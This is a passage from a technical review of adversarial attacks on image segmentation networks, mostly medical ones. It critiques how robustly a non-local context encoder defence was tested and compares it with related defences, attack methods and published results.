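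The last item, the adaptive attack, is the most demanding. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined, although nearly all had already faced attacks described as adaptive. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so their result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. It is still a poor record for defences that had mostly been tested more rigorously than the NLCEN.

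An adaptive attack on the NLCEN might make the weighted averages at lung positions draw on the background instead of on other lung positions. It could also make the features in an inner layer match those of a different image, as Tramèr and colleagues did against several defences. The attacker could also use the four rough masks, whose gradients bypass the refinement phase.

Some parts of the 2019 test are sound. The attack had full access to the complete network. It took the gradient from the final mask alone, which fits the advice of Tramèr and colleagues, who warn against extra loss terms unless an attack needs them. The attack code evidently worked, because the rival networks' masks collapsed. The printed loss lacks a minus sign, and an attack that followed it literally would have improved the masks.

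### Were 36 steps enough?

If each step changes a pixel by one grey level, at least 34 of the 36 steps must go in the same direction for the pixel to reach the 32-level limit. If nine steps go the other way, the pixel ends up 27 − 9 = 18 levels from its original value. Many pixels may therefore have changed by much less than the nominal budget allowed.

Carlini et al. say that white-box attacks with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 1 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps on common photograph datasets, depending on the dataset. He et al. used 10 steps. Carlini et al. add that the number of steps required generally grows in proportion to the budget, so a budget of 32 would need about four times as many as a budget of 8.

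Attacks on segmentation usually need more steps than attacks on classifiers. The history of DDC-AT, an early attempt to apply adversarial training to segmentation, shows how far the number of steps and the choice of attack can affect the result. The table gives its Jaccard index on everyday photographs, averaged over the labels, at a budget of 8. The PGD scores come from *SegPGD* (2022), and the last three rows come from Croce and colleagues:

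| Attack | Steps | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.759 |
| PGD | 10 | 0.285 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.190 |
| PGD | 40 | 0.143 |
| PGD | 100 | 0.105 |
| CosPGD | 300 | 0.032 |
| SegPGD | 300 | 0.013 |
| SEA | 3 runs of 300 | 0.000 |

Croce and colleagues found that the defence failed against their strongest attack, which left only 0.2% of pixels with the right label even at a budget of 2. The defence had seemed to preserve over a third of the clean score after 10 steps.

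An undefended network of the same design fell to 0.052 after 10 steps of PGD, and only slightly further, to 0.034, after 100. A short attack is enough to defeat a weak network, so the rival networks' failure on lung segmentation does not show that 36 steps were enough to test the NLCEN.

Testing with short attacks can even rank networks in the wrong order of robustness. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) compared two standard segmentation networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3. PSPNet appeared more robust after three steps of SegPGD, but DeepLabV3 appeared more robust from five steps onwards. The claim by He and colleagues that the NLCEN is the most robust of six networks could be wrong for the same reason. However, its lead on lungs over the four rivals that failed is so large that a modestly stronger attack would probably not reverse it.

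### Attacks made for segmentation

Ordinary PGD wastes effort on pixels that are already wrong, and all three of the newer attacks try to avoid this.

SegPGD gives correctly labelled pixels a weight of 1 − λ and wrongly labelled ones a weight of λ. At step t of T, λ = (t − 1)/(2T), so the attack starts with only the correctly labelled pixels and ends by weighting both groups almost equally. Ignoring the wrongly labelled pixels throughout works less well because some of them become correctly labelled again.

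CosPGD replaces this split with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label. With two labels, a pixel whose true label has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.99, and one at 0.1 gets 0.11. Agnihotri and colleagues report that 100 steps at a budget of 8 cut DeepLabV3's mean Jaccard index to 0.068 with PGD, 0.027 with SegPGD and almost zero with CosPGD. Croce and colleagues instead found that SegPGD left fewer correct pixels than CosPGD in all 18 combinations of network and budget they tried. Because these results conflict, it makes sense to run more than one attack.

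The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) from Croce and colleagues runs three attacks and keeps the worst result. The first uses a bounded loss whose gradient fades as a pixel's prediction gets worse. The second leaves misclassified pixels out of the loss, and the third does the same but gives more weight to rare labels. Each attack spends the first 30% of its steps at twice the permitted perturbation budget, the next 30% at one and a half times, and the rest at the permitted budget. Croce and colleagues added this schedule because ordinary runs sometimes got stuck even on networks with informative gradients. SEA lowered pixel accuracy by up to 17.2 percentage points more than SegPGD.

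These figures probably exaggerate what the new losses would add against the NLCEN. He and colleagues lowered the loss for the inverted mask, which already gives little weight to pixels with the wrong label. Their loss has a different weakness, which is that it rewards progress on stubborn pixels even when no label changes. Compare two possible perturbations, each affecting ten correctly labelled pixels:

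- The first lowers the probability of the true label from 0.9999 to 0.9 at each pixel. The attacker's loss falls by 69, but every label stays correct.
- The second lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4. The loss falls by only 4, but all ten labels flip.

An attack that minimises this loss would choose the first. If the network labels most of the background with near certainty, the attack may focus mostly on those pixels and miss ones it could flip along the edge of the lung.

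Testing the encoder with SEA alone would not establish its robustness either. SEA includes no gradient-free attack, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overestimate the robustness of defences that mask their gradients.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Some algebra shows how much noise the NLCE's averaging can remove. Suppose a feature map has n = 256 positions, as a 16 × 16 map does, and the non-local operation takes their plain average. If the noise at each position has standard deviation σ and any two positions have correlation ρ, then the variance of the average is

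σ² [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If the noise is independent across positions, the correlation ρ is 0 and averaging cuts the standard deviation to σ/16, removing 94% of the noise. With a correlation of only 0.1, it falls to 0.32σ, so averaging removes about two-thirds of the noise, and it removes none if every position shifts by the same amount.

An attacker can aim for the last case. If the non-local weights stay fixed, the average can then shift as far as any single feature can, however many positions it covers.

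The residual connection prevents a 16-fold improvement even for independent noise. If the block adds the average to the original feature without rescaling it, the signal doubles while the standard deviation of the noise stays at about σ, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves only twofold. A shift common to all positions doubles along with the signal, so the ratio does not improve.

The inverted mask is close to the worst case for this defence, because the defence computes the output at each lung position mainly from other lung positions, and the attacker needs the same change at all of them. Neighbouring features share input pixels, so the layers before the block determine whether the attacker can shift all the features fully at once.

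### When are two lungs harder to erase than one?

A simple model shows when a link between the lungs would raise the attacker's cost under a per-pixel budget.

Let the image provide evidence of +1 for each lung. Without a link, a lung's score is its own evidence. With a link, the score is 0.7 times its own evidence plus 0.3 times that of the other lung. The attacker has to bring the score of an erased lung down to −0.5 and keep the score of a preserved lung at +0.5 or higher. These are the smallest changes in evidence, per side, that achieve this:

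| Attack | Without a link | With a link |
|---|---|---|
| Erase both lungs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Erase the left lung and preserve the right | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Erase the left lung, altering only the left side | 1.5 | 2.14 |

In the first row, both pieces of evidence fall to −0.5, so any weighted average of them is also −0.5. In the second row, the attacker has to push the left evidence down to −1.25 to overcome support from the right lung, and raise the right evidence to +1.25 to offset the negative evidence from the left. In the third row, the right side keeps contributing +0.3 whatever the attacker does.

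The link would also help against an attacker with an L2 budget. Erasing the left lung, whatever happened to the right, would take a change with an L2 norm of 1.97, compared with 1.5 without the link.

He and colleagues tested the case in the first row, under a per-pixel budget. So if the NLCEN's score under attack is accurate, the link between the lungs is a poor explanation for it, at least as far as a linear model can show. A better test of the anatomical argument would be to erase one lung from the image, leave the other intact, and compare networks with and without the NLCE.

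### Has anyone attacked the network again?

*SegPGD* cites the NLCEN paper, but its main experiments attack PSPNet and DeepLabV3. Agnihotri and colleagues and Croce and colleagues also use other networks in their main experiments. These are only three papers from a large literature, so a replication may exist elsewhere. The NLCEN paper gives no link to code or trained weights, so anyone repeating the test would probably have to rebuild and retrain the network first.

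An attack with 1,000 steps would be computationally manageable. If the two hours that He and colleagues needed per budget were for the 36-step attack, 1,000 steps would take about 56 hours per budget on the same graphics card.

A transfer attack would take even less computation and might be more informative. Carlini and colleagues recommend computing it on the undefended version of the same network. He and colleagues had already trained such a version for their ablation, and it shared its frozen layers with the versions that had an NLCE. On Bortsova and colleagues' radiographs, transfer attacks between two networks of the same design did far more damage at about 20 levels than the white-box attack did to the NLCEN at 32. If perturbations computed without the NLCE damaged the NLCEN more than the direct attack did, that would show that the direct attack had failed to find them.

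## What other defences use information from the whole image?

*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) uses a transfer attack from an undefended network to test a method that links every pixel in an image to every other. The method had appeared to protect against attacks because it produced poor gradients for computing them.

### Conditional random fields

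A conditional random field (CRF) is a statistical model that adjusts a network's labels so that related pixels tend to agree. The dense version links all pairs of pixels, about 2.1 billion of them in a 256 × 256 image. It gives every possible mask y an energy and prefers masks whose energy is low:

E(y) = Σᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ kᵢⱼ · [yᵢ ≠ yⱼ]

The first term is the cost of each pixel's label, which is low if the network considers that label likely. The bracket is 1 if two pixels have different labels and 0 if they match, so kᵢⱼ is the penalty for separating pixels i and j. In the usual form,

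kᵢⱼ = w₁ exp(−d²/2a² − c²/2b²) + w₂ exp(−d²/2s²)

where d is the distance between the pixels and c is their difference in colour. Nearby pixels of similar colour are the most expensive to separate. Every pair has a link, but the links fade with distance at a rate set by the bandwidths a and s. Finding the best mask exactly would take far too long, so programs use mean-field inference, in which each pixel repeatedly updates its label probabilities from the weighted votes of all the others.

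Adversarial noise varies sharply from pixel to pixel, so a model that smooths the labels might resist it. To test this, Arnab and colleagues compared FCN8s, a standard convolutional network, with CRF-RNN, which is FCN8s with a CRF as its last stage. On everyday photographs, CRF-RNN was clearly more robust to attacks aimed at producing any wrong label. However, stronger smoothing by the CRF didn't make it more robust. Robustness was instead associated with confidence. CRF-RNN gave its chosen labels an average probability of 99.1%, compared with 95.2% for FCN8s.

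Correct pixels with high confidence contribute little to the gradient of the ordinary loss. At the average confidences above, a correct pixel's weight (1 minus its probability) is 0.048 in FCN8s and 0.009 in CRF-RNN. The gradient's overall size doesn't affect FGSM, so the CRF presumably weakens the attack by making some pixels so certain that they add almost nothing to the gradient, leaving the other pixels to determine the perturbation.

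Arnab and colleagues got past the CRF in two ways. FGSM perturbations computed on plain FCN8s damaged CRF-RNN more than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself. And when the attack aimed for the least likely label at each pixel, which gives a strong gradient even at confident pixels, the two networks were about equally fragile. (One sentence in the paper's discussion says that CRFs give no robustness to untargeted attacks, but its figures show this for targeted ones.)

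The second result mildly supports the non-local context encoder. He and colleagues used an inverted mask as their target, which with only two labels is nearly the same as the least likely label at every pixel. High confidence in the final mask therefore probably does not explain the NLCEN's scores. Saturation inside the block or an attack with too few steps could still explain them.

### Several scales at once

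A network can also use information from more of an image if it processes a shrunken copy. At half size, the same receptive field covers twice the width of the scene. DeepLab v2, the most robust network that Arnab and colleagues tested, processes each photograph at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel.

They attacked it with the iterative targeted attack at a budget of 8 grey levels. The table gives the percentage of the clean Jaccard index that survived:

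| Network version | Attack computed at 50% | Attack computed at 100% | Attack computed on all three scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% scale only | 18.0 | 96.9 | 20.0 |
| 100% scale only | 100.0 | 15.5 | 16.8 |
| Three scales combined | 99.6 | 91.9 | 21.5 |

Perturbations computed at one scale do almost no harm at another, so the combined network looks very safe until the attacker includes all three scales. Under that attack it keeps 21.5% of its score, only six points more than the version that sees the full-size image alone. Other researchers had proposed resizing each image at random before classifying it, which exploits the same weakness in single-scale attacks. Attackers defeated that defence by accounting for the resizing.

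Arnab and colleagues also tested DilatedNet with and without its "context" module, a set of extra layers that widen the receptive field. The module made the network more accurate on clean images but slightly less robust at every budget on street scenes and at most budgets on the other photographs. PSPNet, which pools features over the whole image, was the most accurate network on clean photographs but was less robust than multiscale DeepLab v2. Those two networks differ in many ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about context. The DilatedNet comparison is better evidence because only the module changes, but the widened receptive field still doesn't cover the whole image.

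### Non-local blocks with adversarial training

The defence most similar to the NLCE appeared in the same year. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2019) noticed that an attack too faint to see in a photograph produces obvious noise in a classifier's feature maps, with strong activations in regions that contain nothing relevant. They added blocks to the network to average out this noise.

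The layout is almost the same as in the NLCEN. Four blocks follow the four main groups of layers in a ResNet, and each one adds a non-local average to the features it receives. The blocks have no codebook. They average the features themselves instead of a transformed copy, and a 1 × 1 convolution then sets how much of the average to mix in.

The main difference is the training. Xie and colleagues trained only on attacked photographs, generating each with 30 steps of PGD at a budget of 16. For the plain 152-layer ResNet, this took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors. They then attacked the trained networks at the same budget and measured the percentage of photographs classified correctly, out of 1,000 possible categories:

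| Network | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same with four non-local blocks | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |

The blocks add between 3 and 4 points at every length of attack. This gain is credible, because the attack computed its gradients through the blocks and its effect had levelled off by 2,000 steps. But the gain is small compared with the roughly 13 points that either network loses when the attack runs for 2,000 steps instead of 10. Xie and colleagues' attack tried to get each photograph classified as one random category. An attack that accepted any wrong category would be easier and would probably lower all these scores.

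Even the gain of 3 or 4 points under attack may have little to do with resisting perturbations. On clean photographs, the adversarially trained network scored 62.3% without the blocks and 65.3% with them, a gain of almost the same size. After 2,000 attack steps, the network kept 63% of its clean accuracy without the blocks and 65% with them. The blocks may mainly help a network learn from noisy training images, which would make it more accurate on both clean and attacked images.

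Xie and colleagues ran the control missing from the NLCE experiments. They replaced each block with a "null" version that keeps the extra convolution but does no averaging, and it performed worse than every version that averaged. The added layers alone therefore do not explain the gain. But averaging over a 3 × 3 neighbourhood also beat the null block in the white-box tests, so some of the benefit does not need information from distant parts of the image.

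The gap between non-local and local filters was larger against transfer attacks. Xie and colleagues used five attack programs from a 2017 competition, with a budget of 32, and counted a photograph as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The plain network scored 43.1%, the null block 44.1%, the local filters between 43.6% and 44.4%, and the non-local blocks 46.2% or 46.4%, depending on the weighting method. Putting such a block after every residual unit raised the score to 49.5%.

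Averaging can also lower accuracy. When Xie and colleagues removed the 1 × 1 convolution, which let the network control how the average entered its features, accuracy after 100 steps fell to 36.8%, below the 41.7% of the network with no blocks.

Xie and colleagues also trained the networks on ordinary photographs only, as He and colleagues did with the NLCEN. The blocks then made no real difference to clean accuracy, 79.1% against 78.9%. They report no attacks on these versions. Their paper therefore supports non-local averaging as a modest addition to adversarial training, but not the larger claim for the NLCEN, that such a block protects a network trained without attacked images.

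### Replacing features with learned codes

The NLCE uses its codebook only to decide how much to scale each channel. VQ-UNet, the network in *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation* (Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues, 2022), uses a codebook to replace the features themselves. It replaces every feature at the bottleneck, the coarsest level of a U-Net, with the nearest of 1,024 learned vectors.

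If a feature sits exactly on a codeword, the replacement erases any shift smaller than half the distance to the nearest other codeword. Features rarely sit exactly on one. Suppose the codewords are the numbers 0 and 1. A feature of 0.1 can rise by almost 0.4 without any effect, because it still rounds to 0. If a feature of 0.45 rises by just 0.06, the output changes from 0 to 1. The method removes small shifts that stay on one side of a boundary but enlarges those that cross it, so an attacker would look for features near a boundary.

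Santhirasekaram and colleagues hoped to derive a single safe distance for the whole codebook from the average gap between neighbouring vectors. They abandoned the idea because the gaps varied too much. On the JSRT radiographs, half the gap averaged 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

The VQ-UNet experiments tested random noise and changes of scanner or hospital. Under several kinds of random noise, the features at the bottleneck changed very little in VQ-UNet but a great deal in an ordinary U-Net. The two networks differed much less in their masks. With the strongest Gaussian noise, the Dice score on abdominal CT organs fell from 0.77 to 0.75 for U-Net and from 0.80 to 0.79 for VQ-UNet. Because the noise had so little effect on the undefended U-Net's score, it was a poor test of a defence. Changes of scanner or hospital were harder for the networks. On the more difficult of two shifts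 between chest radiograph collections, the Dice score was 0.82 for U-Net and 0.85 for VQ-UNet, and on one of the prostate MRI shifts it was 0.62 for U-Net and 0.71 for VQ-UNet.

Santhirasekaram and colleagues leave adversarial perturbations to future work, so there is no evidence yet for VQ-UNet as a defence against them. It has two likely weaknesses. The skip connections carry features from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the codebook, and they acknowledge that the design only reduces the effect of a perturbation instead of removing it. Rounding to the nearest codebook vector also has no useful gradient, so a naive gradient-based attack would fail even if the network were vulnerable. An attacker could get around this by copying the gradient across the rounding step unchanged, as the network's own training does.

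The paper compares the codebook to an atlas, a reference map of normal anatomy. The comparison is loose, because the method picks a vector for each position separately and the codebook does not require the vectors to form a sensible organ. Santhirasekaram and colleagues expect the method to suit organs better than tumours, whose shapes vary too much for a limited set of codes.

### Limiting the output to plausible anatomy

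Ordinary segmentation networks can produce anatomically implausible masks. Bohlender (2021), in *A survey on shape-constraint deep learning for medical image segmentation*, lists fragmented structures and stray islands of pixels among the common faults, and describes the growing use of random fields and statistical shape models to prevent them. Restricting a network's output to plausible organ shapes might also limit what an attacker can achieve.

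A network that segments a round organ at a known position might be restricted to drawing circles centred there, with radii between 18 and 22 pixels. If the organ's true radius is 22 pixels, no perturbation can push the Dice score below 0.80, which is the score for the 18-pixel circle. The restriction also limits accuracy when there is no attack. For an organ with a radius of 26 pixels, the best mask the network can draw has a Dice score of 0.83. A narrower range of shapes would give better protection but worse masks for unusual patients.

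Most methods called shape priors do not impose such a limit. *Multi-Structure Deep Segmentation with Shape Priors and Latent Adversarial Regularization* (2021) compresses each mask into a short code and trains a second network to distinguish the codes of real masks from those of predicted ones. The segmentation network is trained to make the two indistinguishable. In *Context-aware virtual adversarial training for anatomically-plausible segmentation*, Wang, Pedersoli and Zhang (2021) generate examples that lead to impossible masks, such as those with holes or disconnected parts, and train the network to avoid such masks. In both papers, "adversarial" refers to a training technique meant to produce plausible masks on ordinary images. Neither penalty applies after training, so a perturbation can still push the network towards an impossible shape.

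Another approach changes what the network predicts. *FCSN* (2022) describes a network that outputs an object's Fourier coefficients, numbers that each describe the whole object, instead of a label for every pixel. *FCSN* argues that a more flexible architecture only makes it possible for a network to use global patterns, and that training may still lead it to rely on local shortcuts. This also applies to the NLCE, whose non-local operation allows the network to use information from one lung when segmenting the other, although the pixel-wise loss does not require it to.

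### A shape prior under attack

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Study of Convolutional Neural Network for Lumbar Disk Shape Reconstruction*, attacked a network that takes a 128 × 128 MRI crop centred on one spinal disk and produces two outputs. One is an ordinary pixel mask. The other is a contour of 176 points, which fully connected layers compute from the encoder's features, so every point can depend on the entire crop.

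Chen and colleagues trained the same network on different ranges of shapes. They began with disks from 80 patients and used principal component analysis to find the main ways the shapes vary. They generated 640,000 artificial disks for each training set, warping real images to fit. The narrow set used three components, which cover 70.5% of the variation between patients, and the broad set used ten, which cover 91.4%.

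They attacked each output separately with up to 100 steps of PGD from a random starting point. The table shows Dice scores for the narrow and broad sets, with and without adversarial training, and with budgets converted to grey levels:

| Training | Contour, clean | Contour, 8 levels | Contour, 18 levels | Mask, clean | Mask, 18 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow shapes | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
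| Broad shapes | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Narrow, adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Broad, adversarial training | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

With broad training, the contour's score fell to 0.14 even though its layers had access to the whole crop, so access to the whole image was not enough here.

The narrow training set limited the damage to the contour, whose score stayed at 0.62 even at a budget of 51 levels. This is consistent with the network having learned to draw only a small family of shapes. The restriction is learned rather than built into the output, because the shape model was used only to generate the training images. The pixel mask from the same network had no such protection and lost all overlap with the true disk.

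A Dice score of 0.62 also makes the contour look more accurate than it is. Every crop has a disk at its centre, so almost any disk-shaped outline drawn there will overlap the true one. The average distance between predicted and true contour points rose from 2.5 to 10.5, presumably in pixels, an error far too large for measuring how badly a disk has degenerated.

Adversarial training on the broad set gave higher clean accuracy than the narrow shape prior and a better contour score at 18 levels, 0.83. At that budget, combining adversarial training with narrow shapes did no better on the contour than adversarial training with broad ones. The narrow prior had an advantage again at larger budgets, with contour scores of 0.795 against 0.765 at about 26 levels and 0.69 against 0.61 at 51. Training on random noise of the same maximum size gave no useful protection.

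### A plausible mask can still be wrong

A shape prior would probably have blocked the heart symbols that Bortsova and colleagues imposed on chest radiographs, since no patient's heart has that outline. It would be much less effective against the attack by Ozbulak and colleagues, which made networks reproduce another patient's true mask, because that mask is plausible by definition. A mask that makes a disk look slightly less worn than it is, or gives a lesion a smoother border, is also plausible.

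In the circle example, an attacker who shrinks the radius from 22 to 18 pixels reduces the organ's measured area by a third, yet the result is still a permitted shape. The attacker with the strongest motive, such as a trial sponsor who wants tumours to look smaller, needs this kind of error.

In *Intelligent image synthesis to attack a segmentation CNN using adversarial learning*, Chen, Bentley and colleagues (2019) built an attack on abdominal organ segmentation that deforms the anatomy in a CT image and changes its appearance. The attacker can specify how far the Dice score should fall. A modest fall could leave every organ with an ordinary shape, giving a check on shape alone little to detect.

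In the spinal disk study, the researchers altered a lung CT image until the network produced almost the same contour and mask as it did for a real spinal disk. The altered image still looked like a noisy lung scan, so a plausible mask does not prove that the image contains the organ. They tried to detect such images by having the network reconstruct its input and flagging images with large reconstruction errors, but this performed worse than guessing.

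A plausibility check is still useful because it removes crude errors, including the all-background and inverted masks that most experiments aim for. The attacker must then produce a mask that is wrong but plausible, which may take a larger perturbation. To measure how much larger, a researcher would have to choose targets from the permitted shapes, attack the network with and without the check, and score the clinical measurement as well as the overlap.

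### Context and attention in later medical work

Researchers have adopted non-local blocks for medical segmentation mostly because they improve accuracy. *DNL-Net* (2022), for example, outlines blood vessels with a less computationally demanding version and justifies it by overlap scores, speed and memory use. Claims that context protects medical networks from attack have come more often from work on tasks other than segmentation.

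In *Anatomical Context Protects Deep Learning from Adversarial Perturbations in Medical Imaging*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied networks that estimate a person's age from a brain MRI scan. They compared a conventional network with a hybrid that also receives features based on anatomical context, and concluded that the context protects against adversarial perturbations. The result is encouraging, but these networks output a single number per scan rather than a segmentation. The hybrid may also appear more robust than it is if separate software computes the extra features and the attack cannot send gradients through that software, because the attacker has then not really tried to change those features. An adaptive attack would perturb the scan to alter both the features and the hybrid's image input.

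*DFU-GCNet* (2026) uses global-context attention to classify diabetic foot ulcers. It reached 96.2% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.02 and 94.8% with a budget of 0.03. The paper claims this confirms that global attention makes the network learn medically relevant shapes instead of easily corrupted pixel patterns.

That conclusion is much too strong, because one-step FGSM is a weak attack and does not adapt to the attention mechanism. The attack budgets may also be smaller than they look. The same network kept 96.7% accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.60, which would obscure a photograph whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the paper instead measures both the noise and the attack after dividing pixel values by their standard deviation, as is usual, a budget of 0.02 is only about one grey level. A much better test would be to run PGD for several hundred steps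 on the classifier with and without its attention layers.

Broader studies of medical segmentation have focused on training. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) uses U-Net and SegNet for its segmentation experiments, and neither has a non-local block. *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) proposes its own architecture, ROG, and tests it on ten segmentation tasks with and without a fast form of adversarial training. This training generally improved robustness, with little loss of clean accuracy in most tasks.

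The study's choice of attack also made a large difference. A summary score for robustness was 0.48 under ordinary PGD but fell to 0.30 under AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. The Square attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients, also consistently found damaging perturbations.

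## Can wide context make a network easier to attack?

A layer that carries helpful information across an image can also carry a perturbation. In the earlier model of two linked lungs, each lung's score was 0.7 times its own evidence plus 0.3 times the other lung's, and both started with evidence of +1. Suppose an attacker can alter only the right side of the image and wants to lower the left lung's score to −0.5. The attacker can do this by lowering the right lung's evidence to −4, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−4) = −0.5. This would be impossible without the link, because nothing on the right would affect the left lung's score.

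This takes a change of 5, more than the 2.14 needed to attack the left side directly. But a non-local layer computes its weights from the image, so the attacker may be able to change them too. If the attacker raised the weight on the right side from 0.3 to 0.9, evidence of −0.67 there would be enough, a change of only 1.67.

### Altering one region to relabel another

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested this on photographs of streets. In their indirect attack, the attacker perturbs one region to change the labels in another. Two masks define the attack. The perturbation mask M is 1 at pixels the attacker may alter and 0 elsewhere. The fooling mask F is 1 at pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. The two regions do not overlap. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

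Σ₍F=1₎ J(target label, f(x + M·δ)) + Σ₍F=0₎ J(original label, f(x + M·δ))

Here f is the network and J is the usual loss at one pixel, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label. The first sum moves the predictions at the chosen pixels towards the attacker's labels. The second keeps every other label as it was on the clean image, so the mask still looks like a plausible street.

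The attacker's goal was to give every vehicle and person the label of the nearest background, such as road or building, by altering only background pixels. Nakka and Salzmann used 150 photographs of 1024 × 512 pixels in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the image. They ran PGD for up to 100 steps and stopped once 90% of the chosen pixels had the target label, so 90% is the ceiling in this table. The last four columns give the percentage of chosen pixels that took the attacker's label, depending on how far the altered pixels had to be from any vehicle or person:

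| Network | Main way of taking in context | Clean Jaccard | Any distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Stacked convolutions | 0.66 | 64 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DRN | Convolutions with widely spaced sampling points | 0.64 | 86 | 22 | 3 | 1 |
| DANet | Weighted sum over all positions | 0.67 | 90 | 81 | 43 | 10 |
| PSPNet | Pooling at several scales | 0.73 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 23 |
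| PSANet | Learned links between all positions | 0.72 | 90 | 71 | 65 | 47 |

FCN, PSPNet and PSANet all use a 50-layer ResNet, so the difference probably comes mainly from how they gather context. FCN's result also fits the measurements by Luo and colleagues, whose street-scene network had an effective receptive field about 150 pixels across. A pixel 100 pixels from the one being classified would lie outside such a field, so even a strong attack that changed it would have little effect.

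The distant perturbations were large. The budget was 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, and at a distance of 100 pixels the largest change averaged between 64 and 97 grey levels for the four networks other than DRN. These results show that distant changes can affect a network's predictions, but not that an attacker could make them unnoticed. When the attacker could alter background up to the edge of the objects, a budget of about 2.5 grey levels was enough to relabel 79% to 85% of the chosen pixels in the three networks with image-wide context, compared with 29% in FCN.

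The attack success rate for PSPNet under an L2 budget at a distance of 100 pixels is uncertain, because the main results give 23% but the supplement to the 2019 version gives 56%. The L-infinity figures agree in both places.

Context explains Nakka and Salzmann's results better than accuracy does. They conclude that more accurate segmentation networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but DRN was slightly less accurate than FCN and easier to attack. Their supplement includes a U-Net they trained themselves, which reached a Jaccard index of only 0.337 on clean images. An attack from 100 pixels away still relabelled 60% of the chosen pixels. A network that segments this badly may be fragile for other reasons, so a well-trained medical U-Net may not be as exposed.

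### Small patches and whole-image attacks

To attack through only a few places, Nakka and Salzmann divided the background into rectangles of 120 × 60 pixels and added a penalty for each rectangle that the perturbation used. They then kept the most effective rectangles and optimised the perturbation again. With 95% of the background unchanged, the attack relabelled 44% of the targeted pixels in PSANet and 21% in both PSPNet and DANet, but only 1% in FCN. On everyday photographs from another collection, PASCAL VOC, the figures were 69% for PSANet and 12% for FCN.

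They also made universal patches, each of which is a single pattern that works on many images. They computed a patch for each network from 100 street photographs, placed it at the centre of 400 others, and counted every pixel whose label changed. The patch could change pixel values by up to 77 grey levels:

| Network | Patch covering 1% of the image | 2.3% | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
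| DRN | 3 | 8 | 14 | 28 |
| DANet | 4 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
| PSPNet | 3 | 11 | 27 | 83 |
| PSANet | 37 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

These counts include the pixels under the patch, which is why even FCN loses a few per cent. In the larger cases, the damage spreads far beyond the patch in the networks with image-wide context. The pattern was weaker on PASCAL VOC, where a patch covering 2.3% of the image changed 8% of labels in PSANet and 7% in FCN. A gap opened only at larger sizes, with a patch covering 9% of the image changing 56% of labels in PSANet and 20% in FCN.

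He and colleagues let their attack alter every pixel, so the most relevant results for their defence are those from Nakka and Salzmann's whole-image attacks on four networks. These attacks changed 92% of PSANet's pixel labels with perturbations whose largest change averaged about 13 levels, and 90% of FCN's with perturbations of about 26. At about 15 levels, they changed 83% of PSPNet's labels and 82% of DANet's. Context did not protect these networks and may have made them easier to fool, as the linear account of sensitivity would predict if a wider field adds to the total weight of the inputs.

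DANet is the closest of these networks to the NLCEN because one of its attention modules works like the non-local operation. Another works on the channels. PSANet also connects every position to every other, using one branch to collect information and another to distribute it. PSPNet pools over fixed regions, much as SLSDeep does. DANet was less vulnerable than PSANet and PSPNet to changes 100 or more pixels away and to the larger universal patches. This comparison does not clearly show that the non-local operation is the riskiest way to add context or that pooling is safer.

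### How one position can capture the average

In a plain average over 256 positions, each has a weight of 1/256. If 255 positions have the value +1, an attacker would have to push the last one to −255 to bring the average to zero. A softmax-weighted average is easier to exploit because the attacker can increase a position's weight as well as change its value.

Suppose a lung position in a 16 × 16 feature map computes equal dot products with all 256 positions, and every position contributes +1. The attacker controls one position and makes it contribute −1. The attacker also changes its feature so that its dot product exceeds the others by a margin m. Its weight becomes eᵐ / (eᵐ + 255):

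| Margin m | Weight on the attacked position | Weight on the other 255 together | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.927 | 0.85 |
| 5.5 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.921 | 0.079 | −0.84 |
| 10 | 0.989 | 0.011 | −0.98 |

At a margin of 10, one position out of 256 almost entirely determines the average. The residual connection limits the damage. If the original feature is still +1, the output falls from 1.99 to 0.02, so the lung signal nearly disappears but does not reverse.

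A large margin does not always require a large change to any one channel. If the lung position's list has 64 entries of size 0.5, and the attacker shifts each matching entry at the other position by 0.3 in the direction that raises the dot product, the total increase is 64 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9.6. With 16 channels, the increase would be only 2.4, and the weight would be 4% instead of 98%.

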